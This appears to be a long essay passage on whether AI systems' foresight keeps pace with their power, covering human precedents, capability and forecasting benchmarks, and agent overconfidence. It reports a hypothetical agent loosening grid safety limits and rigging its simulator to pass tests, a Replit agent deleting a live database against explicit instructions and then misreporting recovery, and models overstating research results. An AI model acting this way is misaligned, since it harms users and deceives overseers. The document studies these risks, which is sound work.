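Gan illustrates this with an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe over that period at 75% if nobody slows down. Other forecasters give much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe. Gan also infers from the group's judgments that a month of safety research removes about 8% of later hazard, but nobody has measured this effect.

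With these assumptions, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15% if the computing power used to improve AI goes to safety research instead. Late in the period, pausing becomes harmful because the existing AI is already very dangerous and new knowledge has little future risk left to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows AI development from the beginning raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

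We can apply the same formula to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, using years instead of months. The total risk ahead is about 0.43, and standing still adds about 0.001 a year. So a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lets people reduce all later hazard by more than about a quarter of one percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would still reject the delay, because safety in their model comes only from technology and wealth, and people learn nothing from an extra year. A quarter of one percent is a small reduction to expect from a year's research into dangers that people have only begun to study, but a year without that research would only add to the risk.

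## Whether the causes of the human pattern apply to artificial agents

As humanity became more powerful, it kept causing serious harm that it had not foreseen. One can argue by analogy that artificial agents will probably do the same if they become more powerful.

On its own, the human pattern is weak evidence about artificial agents, because human civilization is only one case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating how likely something is to happen again when we know only how often it has happened so far. We add one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divide the first by the second. One success in one trial gives 2/3, not much more than the 1/2 the rule gives before any trials. Even that estimate assumes that the next case is of the same kind, which an AI may not be.

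An inference from humans to artificial agents is stronger if it is based on what causes the human pattern. If one person gets sick after eating a mushroom, we learn little about whether a dog would. But if we know that the mushroom contains a poison that destroys liver cells, and that a dog's liver works much like ours, we can be fairly confident that the dog would get sick too.

Much of the human pattern comes from divided responsibility, slow learning and slow institutions, novelty, the complexity of what people build, and haste under competition. Whether these causes apply to artificial agents depends partly on how many agents there are. A single unified agent would make every decision with one memory and one set of goals. Many copies of one agent would share their training and goals, but each would work on its own task and know only part of what the others knew. Rival agents would have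 different goals or different owners. In 2026, the large AI companies compete with one another and each runs many copies of its own models, so there are both copies and rivals.

### Divided responsibility

In human organizations, the person who knows about a danger is often not the person who can act on it, and each party can blame another, which Beck calls organized irresponsibility. A single unified agent has no departments where a warning could stall. *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay on AI risk from the blog Nintil, adds that such an agent would avoid the coordination costs of a company such as Google, whose employees need meetings and rest. But an agent can have a fact in memory and still fail to use it at the right moment, as people do when they forget an appointment.

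Copies of an AI agent with the same goals have little reason to hide bad news from each other, unlike an officer protecting his unit's reputation. But they can overlook harm that adds up. Suppose 10,000 copies each manage the irrigation of one farm along the same river, and each tries to take 0.02% of the water. Every copy correctly predicts that its own pump makes no visible difference, yet together they are trying to take twice the water available. Copies have one advantage over human farmers, because a copy that knows 9,999 others face the same choice can infer that they will probably decide as it does, and multiply its own effect by 10,000.

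Rival agents can't count on this, and they can blame each other just as companies do. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Ihor Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a scenario from the researcher Andrew Critch in which automated businesses trade with one another. Each part is acceptable to deploy on its own, but the whole economy gradually stops serving human survival.

### Slow learning and slow institutions

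An artificial agent could read every study of asbestos in an afternoon. A company that retrains its model after an accident can replace every copy at once, whereas each new generation of engineers has to learn the lesson again. Rivals would learn less from each other's accidents, because a company may keep them secret. Where people still have to approve a change, their institutions will take as long as before.

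Some of the slowness comes from how long effects take to appear, which faster thinking would not change. Mesothelioma, for example, appears decades after someone breathes in asbestos. *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), similarly argues that a system has to learn about the world by engaging with it, at the pace events unfold.

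Speed can even make this worse. If a harm takes 30 years to show up, an agent that works at 100 times human speed will have done 3,000 years of human work by then. If it has been repeating a mistake, it will have done so 100 times as often as people would have before the first sign of trouble.

### Novelty beyond experience

Jonas's problem of situations without precedent applies to any agent that does new things, whether or not it has copies or rivals. Even an agent that has learned everything in every library has no data about a material nobody has made. Known physical laws help, as they helped Arrhenius, but only with the effects the agent thinks to calculate.

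Copies of an agent with the same training will tend to miss the same dangers, which limits how well they can check each other's work. Rival agents would be better reviewers if their training differed enough and someone got them to share their findings. But they would also create more new situations, since each would be acting in a world that the others were changing.

### The complexity of one's own creations

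In a programming manual from the 1970s, Brian Kernighan and P. J. Plauger joked that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program, so anyone who writes the cleverest program they can is not clever enough to debug it. The reasoning does not depend on the programmer being human. A more capable agent can understand more complicated systems, but it can also build them, and if it builds at the limit of its ability, it will be no better able to debug its work than the human programmer is.

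A unified agent might hold the design of a whole nuclear plant in memory, which no operator at Three Mile Island could do. But the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, so a somewhat larger project would cancel that advantage. When many copies of an agent edit the same software, their changes can interact in ways that none of them designed. If the agents are rivals, there may be no one with access to the whole design.

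An agent's hardest creation to predict would be a successor more capable than itself, for the same reason that Popper thought future discoveries unpredictable.

An agent doesn't have to build at the limit of its ability, however. It could build simpler things and understand them thoroughly, if it had the time and a reason to.

### Haste under competition

Competition is one reason foresight might not keep up with technological power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes races to the bottom, in which the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety get ahead and more careful ones relax their standards to keep up. Careless competitors can also get ahead without anyone changing their standards. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that skips safety tests grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 20%. After ten years the careless company has 69% of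 their combined business, unless an accident stops it first. Kendiukhov imagines developers leaving out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

A single unified agent has no competitors, so it would need some other reason to hurry, such as a goal with a deadline or an expectation that people will soon switch it off. Copies of one agent wouldn't compete for their own sake either, but the company that runs them may have promised a customer results by a certain date.

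| Cause | Single unified agent | Many copies of one agent | Rival agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided responsibility | Mostly absent | Small harms can add up unnoticed | Present |
| Slow learning and institutions | Fast thought, slow experiments | The same, but lessons spread quickly | The same, and owners may hide accidents |
| Novelty beyond experience | Present | Present, with shared blind spots | Present, with more varied blind spots |
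| Complexity of its own creations | Present if it builds at its limit | Present | Present, and nobody may see the whole |
| Haste under competition | Mostly absent | Depends on the owner | Present |

The analogy with human civilization is therefore quite good for rival agents but much weaker for a single unified agent. Even a unified agent would face novelty and slow experiments, and an ambitious one would also face complexity.

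### Too competent for accidents

Many people find it hard to believe that an agent far more intelligent than humans would blunder into a catastrophe. Pinker discusses stories in which an AI told to keep up the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy rewires their brains. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore sees a similar inconsistency in an AI that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but has an absurd idea of benevolence.

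As an argument about accidents in general, this has three premises:

1. To be able to cause a catastrophe, an agent has to model the world well.
2. An agent that models the world well will foresee the catastrophic side effects of its actions.
3. An agent avoids effects that would defeat its goals, and a catastrophe would defeat them.

If all three are true, an agent that is able to cause a catastrophe will not do so by accident.

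#### Does causing a catastrophe require a good model of the world?

A lack of skill keeps an artificial agent from causing a catastrophe that takes a long series of successful steps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. An agent that wrote random code for a power company would struggle to get a single change accepted.

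But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with fairly limited abilities can become highly consequential if it already controls something important or if millions of people use it. Similarly, Midgley could damage the stratosphere without understanding it because factories around the world made his CFCs and customers used them.

Kendiukhov thinks that a moderately superhuman AI could cause a disaster if people responded badly, for instance by ignoring early deaths or openly helping the AI. One of his examples of real incompetence comes from OpenAI, where a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

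Someone replied to Kendiukhov that killing *everyone* would be much harder without superintelligence, because smaller disasters would probably disrupt chip factories and research laboratories first, which would stall AI development. This is a reasonable objection about extinction, but a disaster that stopped the world from making chips would itself be very serious.

#### Does a good model reveal the side effects?

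Jeffrey Heninger (2023) used pinball to show that some things are unpredictable for any intelligence. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become a couple of centimeters, roughly the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023) stress in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to obey physical laws. AI Impacts, the research group that published both pieces, describes such tasks as having a low skill ceiling.

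Others replied that a capable agent would avoid situations it cannot predict. In a discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader wrote that control usually means staying out of situations that call for genius. Another, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a well-designed AI to produce plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that these limits on prediction would not prevent an AI from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

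These are good replies about power, but they are less reassuring about side effects. An agent can avoid relying on a forecast only if it realizes it is relying on one, and selling refrigerators did not seem to require a forecast about the upper atmosphere. If chaos limits what an agent can predict but hardly limits what it can do, it also widens the foresight gap.

Many side effects are not chaotic, and an agent would foresee them if it looked. For example, two chemists worked out within about a year how CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. But an agent looks for what its training has taught it to look for. If it is rewarded for finishing tasks, it will learn to predict whatever affects those tasks, much as Midgley checked CFCs for dangers they might pose in a kitchen.

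#### Would a catastrophe defeat the agent's goals?

A catastrophe for people may not harm the agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore treats intent and competence separately. An AI can competently carry out a plan that ends in a disaster it did not intend.

Marklund and colleagues study this case formally, giving their agent complete knowledge of how its environment works and a fixed objective that only approximates what its designers want. They imagine an agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but could suffer an enormous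 blackout, and an agent with complete knowledge of the grid would know this.

The designers could forbid this trick once they noticed it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ruling out all such tricks in advance takes an impractical amount of information. The number of bits that the designers have to supply about their preferences is at least

D / p

where D measures how far acceptable performance lies above what an agent with a random objective would achieve. Each possible outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might find itself in, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is tiny, the designers can't tell in advance which good outcomes will be available, so they have to describe a great many of them.

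Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best, an agent with a random objective scores about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the designers need at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more, because they think a single safe outcome could take terabytes to describe and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

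The basic proof assumes that learning about one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. In practice, people can explain that flooding towns is bad without listing every town. An extension of the proof lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. Today's language models have also learned from trillions of words, many of which are about what people want. The result therefore shows that perfect foresight is not enough to make an agent safe, but it is a poor guide to how hard it is to describe a safe objective.

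Contrary to the usual assumption, greater competence can make an agent more dangerous in this model. Random behavior is safe, while pursuing the flawed objective as hard as possible causes a catastrophe. An agent between these extremes, with the right limits on its abilities, can do better than no agent at all.

An agent can know what people meant and still have no motive to do it. Pinker might object that an agent that rigs its own tests has misunderstood its instructions, since he counts interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence. But he、himself separates intelligence from motivation when he argues that intelligent machines would have no reason to seize power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, applies a similar point to the AI that drugs people to make them happy. Even if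 that AI didn't think itself infallible, it could listen to their protests, correct its beliefs accordingly and carry on drugging them.

Such an agent is reckless, meaning it acts without giving due weight to harm it might cause. Because the agent itself predicted the harm, better forecasting would not prevent the blackout, just as it would not have saved *Challenger*.

An agent that cares about people may still accept a small risk to them, as parents do when they drive their children to school. If it takes such risks often enough, a catastrophe becomes likely, even if all its risk estimates are correct.

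The premise is more plausible while AI depends on people. Pinker observes that without human cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". As long as human workers run the power stations and chip factories, a catastrophe for them would interfere with almost anything an AI was trying to do. That protection would weaken as robots took over the work.

### The incompetence gap

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, argues that ignorance will remain a danger too. There is always a harder problem, so an AI that has mastered everything people can do will attempt things it cannot yet do reliably. The essay uses the term "incompetence gap" for the distance between what an AI attempts and what it does reliably. Similarly, a rock climber who improves does not necessarily fall less often, because she moves on to harder routes, some of them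 higher.

In the discussion below the essay, its author explained that theoretical knowledge comes mostly from trying things and writing down what happened, so an AI that attempts something radically new will have no existing knowledge to help it. The author fears that it might "accidentally screw up some super-advanced physics" and kill everyone. Such mistakes would give people little protection against a hostile AI, because it would soon be easily able to wipe out humanity.

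One reader asked whether humanity's most advanced mistakes have ever helped the chimpanzees. The error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, did not make people any less dominant over other animals. The author agreed about dominance but thought the reader had mistaken a warning for reassurance. The example also shows that many failures at the limit of ability are harmless. After other mathematicians found the gap in the proof, Wiles repaired it the following year with Richard Taylor, whereas a self-spreading vaccine could not be withdrawn for revision after its release.

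The same reader suggested that existing data contain much practical knowledge that nobody has extracted yet, so an AI might do unprecedented things correctly without new experiments. Arrhenius's calculation is a modest example. Such knowledge probably narrows the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

Another reader expected an extremely capable AI to make almost no mistakes, because it would learn from simulations. A simulation can contain millions of identical parts that obey the same rule, so the AI would need only enough data to learn that rule. It could model atoms to simulate molecules, then use what it learned to simulate cells, people and eventually the world.

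A simulation can predict a harm only if it includes whatever causes the harm. The models that missed the ozone hole left out reactions on cloud particles. Simulating every molecule in the atmosphere would have avoided the mistake, but no computer can do that. The writer Curtis Yarvin, quoted in *Set Sail For Fail?*, notes that rocket engineers still need test stands, although they know the relevant physics. The essay says it is reasonable, but not certain, to expect that such tests will still be needed.

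A more basic weakness in the idea of an incompetence gap is that an agent could close the gap by attempting only what it does reliably. It could also learn from a few failures how overconfident it tends to be, if it survived them. The author expects that some AI systems will become cautious and refuse certain tasks. But a company earns more from an AI that attempts more, and training that rewards only success on hard tasks does little to discourage a model from attempting too much. The gap therefore depends more on incentives than on intelligence. A mediocre agent whose owner pushes it too hard could have a larger gap than a brilliant one with time to spare.

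Where an agent should stop also depends on the stakes. An agent that is right 99% of the time is very useful for proving theorems, since someone can check the proof, but it would be too unreliable for releasing new organisms.

### Shrinking the gap or moving it

Suppose an agent can cause 100 kinds of consequence and predict 90 of them. If both abilities grow tenfold, it can cause 1,000 and predict 900. It still predicts 90%, but the number it can't foresee has risen from 10 to 100, and some of those are probably larger than anything it could cause before. To keep the number at 10, it would have to predict 99%. As an agent improves in general, its unforeseen consequences come from larger actions, and the gap between its power and its foresight shrinks only if foresight improves faster.

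Some improvements add more foresight than power. Better instruments for detecting trace chemicals are one example, and an AI that makes forecasts but cannot act on them could be another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI forecasters could earn people's trust by building a record of accurate predictions. A forecaster helps most if it arrives before the dangerous technology and if the people in charge are allowed to use it. The paper also says to expect developments that nobody has imagined, and that many of the past century's main challenges "were not even close to foreseeable in advance".

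Removing some of an agent's abilities, such as permission to change a power grid's safety limits, also narrows the gap. An agent that keeps its abilities can learn about side effects before they become large by testing its plans on a small scale. If it favors steps it can reverse, the remaining surprises will do less harm.

Avoiding unpredictable situations, as the readers of the pinball analysis recommended, can lead an agent to do less or to control more. An agent that does less has less to predict. But people often make the world more predictable by controlling more of it. In the nineteenth century, engineers straightened the upper Rhine to stop it from flooding the land beside it. Together with the dams that others built later, this made floods rise faster and higher downstream. An agent that took control of a river, a market or the weather to make its plans reliable would face fewer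 small surprises but might cause a much larger one.

An agent would benefit most from extra time when building a successor it cannot fully predict. The reader who trusted simulations conceded that they could not cover smarter AI, because simulating such a system amounts to building it. He thought a wise AI would therefore wait. The universe might last a trillion years, so building a successor 1,000 years earlier would gain the AI only a billionth of that time, and it could spend those 1,000 years making the successor safe. A single unified agent could wait that long, but not one with a rival a month behind.

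## What tests of current AI show about ability and foresight

Researchers test how long a task AI systems can complete and how well those systems predict news events. A few have also asked agents to predict how their own work will turn out. Together, these tests give some idea of whether foresight is keeping up with ability in current AI.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by what it calls a time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on various tasks, then estimate how an AI model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, even if the model needs only five minutes.

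In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software.

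The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although people work at different speeds and some fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. In addition, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January.

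A tenfold increase in task length also reflects a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

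METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

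Horizons seem to be much shorter in ordinary work. The investor Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, as Faisal reports. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours (Naam 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Real assignments are often vague, and nobody has set them up for a computer to check the answer.

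A 50% success rate is also far too low for tasks where failure is dangerous. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested that METR's earlier results roughly fit a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a person. If this still holds, a model that succeeds at 27-hour tasks 50% of the time would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of nearly nine hours, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about 23 minutes.

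An agent's power, meaning how far its effects reach, depends on its access as well as on the length of task it can finish (its horizon). Deleting a company's customer records takes a person a few seconds, so a model with a one-minute horizon can do it if somebody gives it access. A longer horizon adds effects that require many correct steps in a row. It also gives companies a reason to grant more access, because an agent that can work for a whole day is of little use if it has to ask permission every few minutes.

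### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which AI bots and professional human forecasters assign probabilities to future events. A bot is usually one or more language models connected to a news search. To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and does the same for ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

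100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave it. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots score about 18 points. If it was the other way round, they lose 18. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each contest so far. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that the bots would have assigned to the right answer when the professionals assigned it 50%.

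| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of a professional 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The gap in summer 2026 was negligible. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots showed no steady progress over the first four contests, then nearly caught up within a year.

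Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer contest, down from nine in spring. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but that the bots tended to win by larger margins.

Other contests give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the people forecast in only one round, in 2024, while models have kept competing. Good Judgment sells such people's forecasts, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports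 that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those bots. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took first and second place.

Ability and forecasting have both improved quickly, and there is no sign in these figures that forecasting is falling behind. The comparison is loose, though, because the two are measured on unrelated scales. Task length has no obvious maximum, but no forecaster can do better than assigning a probability of 100% to everything that happens, and chance keeps the real limit well below that. AI could therefore keep completing longer tasks while its forecasts hardly improve, because there is less left to gain. Weather forecasters face a similar limit at about two weeks.

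#### What the questions leave out

Forecasters in the spring contest predicted, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before the middle of March. The question writers had already thought of these possibilities. In a similar contest in 1930, nobody would have asked whether Midgley's new coolants would damage the ozone layer, so forecasters could have scored well on every question without knowing about the coolants' most important effect.

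The questions also have to settle within months so that Metaculus can score them, but some harms take much longer to appear, as when asbestos took decades to cause mesothelioma. Forecasters usually predict events they don't influence, such as Tesla's car deliveries, so the bots' forecasts are weak evidence of whether they could predict the effects of their own actions.

### Predicting their own success

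An agent that knows when it is likely to fail can decline a task or ask for help. Researchers divide this skill into calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails. A model that gives 95% to its successes and 90% to its failures discriminates well, but it is badly calibrated if it fails half the time.

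Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. When the researchers penalized failure, the models chose fairly rationally given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted work they should have refused. Only some of them became less overconfident after failing a few times.

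Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after the work. In the most striking result, agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Suppose a company earns $100 from each success and loses $100 from each failure. At the predicted rate, it would make $54 per task on average, but at the actual rate it would lose $56.

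Agents that had not yet started a task tended to be slightly better at telling successes from failures than agents reviewing finished work, although they had less information. Perhaps writing a solution biases an agent toward its own reasoning. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct produced the best calibration. This is encouraging because it means part of the overconfidence depends on how people word the question.

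Agents also misjudge what their work will cost. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and companies charge by the token. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that two runs of the same coding task could differ up to thirtyfold in token use. The models systematically underestimated their own use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Some error is hard to avoid because no single estimate can be right for runs that differ so much, but an unbiased agent would guess too high about as often as too low.

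#### Side effects

There is much less research on whether agents can predict the other effects of their actions. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae and colleagues (2024) showed language models a web page and an action, such as clicking a button, and asked which of two pages would come next. People chose correctly 83% of the time, while the models averaged about 55%, barely better than guessing. The models' mistakes matter because some clicks can't be undone, such as one that buys a nonrefundable ticket.

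Those models are more than two years old, and current ones would certainly do better. In a much harder test from late 2026, researchers gave agents a sample of unknown material, a simulator of how heat passes through it, and a small budget for experiments. The agents had to work out the material's properties, with margins of error, and predict a measurement they were not allowed to make. In some cases the researchers didn't tell the agents that the simulator was wrong, for instance because the real sample contained a glued joint. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled these cases reliably at their default settings, though some slightly weaker models did so with more reasoning effort.

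This is closer to foresight than any question about Tesla, since an agent had to notice that its picture of the world was missing something. But it had a strong hint because it could compare the simulator with an experiment that afternoon, while the chemists who introduced CFCs had no experimental result that contradicted their understanding.

#### Reports on finished work

AI agents can misjudge results they already have. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI described an experiment in which two models tried to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models came closer, though they already knew about the human method.

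Overstating a result is different from failing to predict one. Overstatement could come from poor judgment or from training that rewards reports that sound successful. Either way, people who rely on the report will be less able to predict what the next step will do.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, kept poor track of their resources and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. The researchers call the findings tentative because two questions are a very small sample, and they acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about rapid AI progress.

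People become better calibrated partly by remembering how earlier attempts went. Epoch AI tested whether AI agents learn this way by having them play a board game repeatedly. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Epoch found no evidence that they had become better at learning as they played. The test covered only one game, but it suggests that agents can become more capable without learning much more from their own mistakes.

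### Two accidents with files

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that erased the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and restored it.

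The agent had broken an explicit rule that existed because somebody had foreseen this kind of damage, so the loss was closer to an ignored warning than to a failure of foresight. The agent's mistake about restoring the data is a clearer failure of prediction. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from the ones customers depend on, which protects the data whether or not an agent can predict what a command will do.

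A second accident that month is a better example of unforeseen harm. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and began moving the files. When Windows is told to move a file to a folder that does not exist, it can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the missing folder's name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

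Every move looked successful to the agent. It could have discovered the problem in a second by listing the contents of the new folder after moving one file. An experienced programmer might have made the same mistake once, but would probably have checked before moving the rest.

Neither case shows how often such incidents happen. Millions of people use coding agents, and news outlets don't report it when an agent moves files correctly. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many times agents had permission to delete something important, and companies do not publish that number.

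### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that does damage may have pursued the wrong goal, or it may have behaved erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI's error is of each kind. They gave models the same task many times and used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose an agent should order 10 crates of medicine for a hospital every week.

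| Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 13 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

The last column shows what the researchers call error-incoherence, the share of an agent's error that comes from variance. It describes the kind of errors an agent makes, not how often it makes them, so it can be high whether the agent is wrong every week or once in ten years.

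The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations, and repairs to real software. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and for software they recorded which automated tests each repair passed.

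#### Longer reasoning

Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On every kind of task, their errors became more inconsistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by dividing the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more inconsistent.

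The models were less consistent when they happened to reason for longer than they usually did on the same question. Larger reasoning budgets, however, made most of them slightly more consistent, perhaps because they had more room to notice and correct mistakes. It is therefore unclear whether longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may also reason for longer because it has already made a mistake.

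Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so an average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of one. This works for an exam question, but not for an action like moving the only copy of a file, because ten attempts at it can't be averaged.

#### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were, if anything, less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

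The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that people train into an AI by mistake. If designers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, as with the agent that loosened a power grid's safety limits.

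#### The objection to the word

Critics on LessWrong replied that this technical incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. One imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, yet it almost always achieves its goal and could be a formidable opponent. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Another critic pointed out that good poker players vary their play on purpose.

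The critics also thought the summary of the results was selective, because in many comparisons larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. And they doubted that a small model's wrong answers reveal anything about goals, since a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the chemistry.

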